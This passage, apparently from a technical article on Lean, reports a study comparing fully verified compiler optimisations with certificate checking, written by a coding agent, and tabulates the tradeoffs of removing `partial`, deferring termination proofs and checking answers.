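*Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) later measured the difference in effort. Claude Code wrote each of three optimisations for Axon twice, once with a proof of the optimisation itself and once with certificates. For the removal of unreachable code, the version with certificates took 18 minutes of the agent's active time and 42 new lines of code. The fully verified version took almost six hours, 549 new lines of code and 4,348 new lines of proof.

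Across the experiments, full verification took about 8 to 20 times as much active time as using a checker. The ratio falls to about four if we include the time spent on the checker itself, which other optimisations can reuse. These figures come from one supervisor and one coding agent. They also include the correctness proofs, so they overstate the time needed just to remove `partial`.

Under full verification, the agent also often chose slower algorithms because they were easier to reason about. On the largest benchmark program, the verified pass for replacing variables with constants took almost ten times as long as the unverified pass and its check together. On small programs the verified pass was faster than the other two, because checking took most of their combined time.

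| | What people can prove | What they trust besides the kernel | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `partial` | anything that follows from the code, for every input | the compiler | a termination proof before the function is usable, then a correctness proof |
| Defer the termination proof | the same, for inputs with a termination proof | the compiler, and the library's replacement of `extrinsicFix` by a loop | writing the function in terms of R and F, then the same proofs when somebody needs them |
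| Check the answer | every accepted answer is correct | the compiler | a verified checker, and the time to run it on every answer |

For `sumToFast`, removing `partial` is the best choice because Lean can find the termination proof and the correctness proof takes a few lines. A deferred proof suits functions like `nextPrime`, which people may want to use before anyone proves that there are infinitely many primes. Checking is most attractive when the algorithm is complicated or changes often, since a new version needs no new proof unless the checker has to change. Rinard suggests using checks while developers are still improving an optimisation, and verifying the optimisation itself once they have settled on what it should do.
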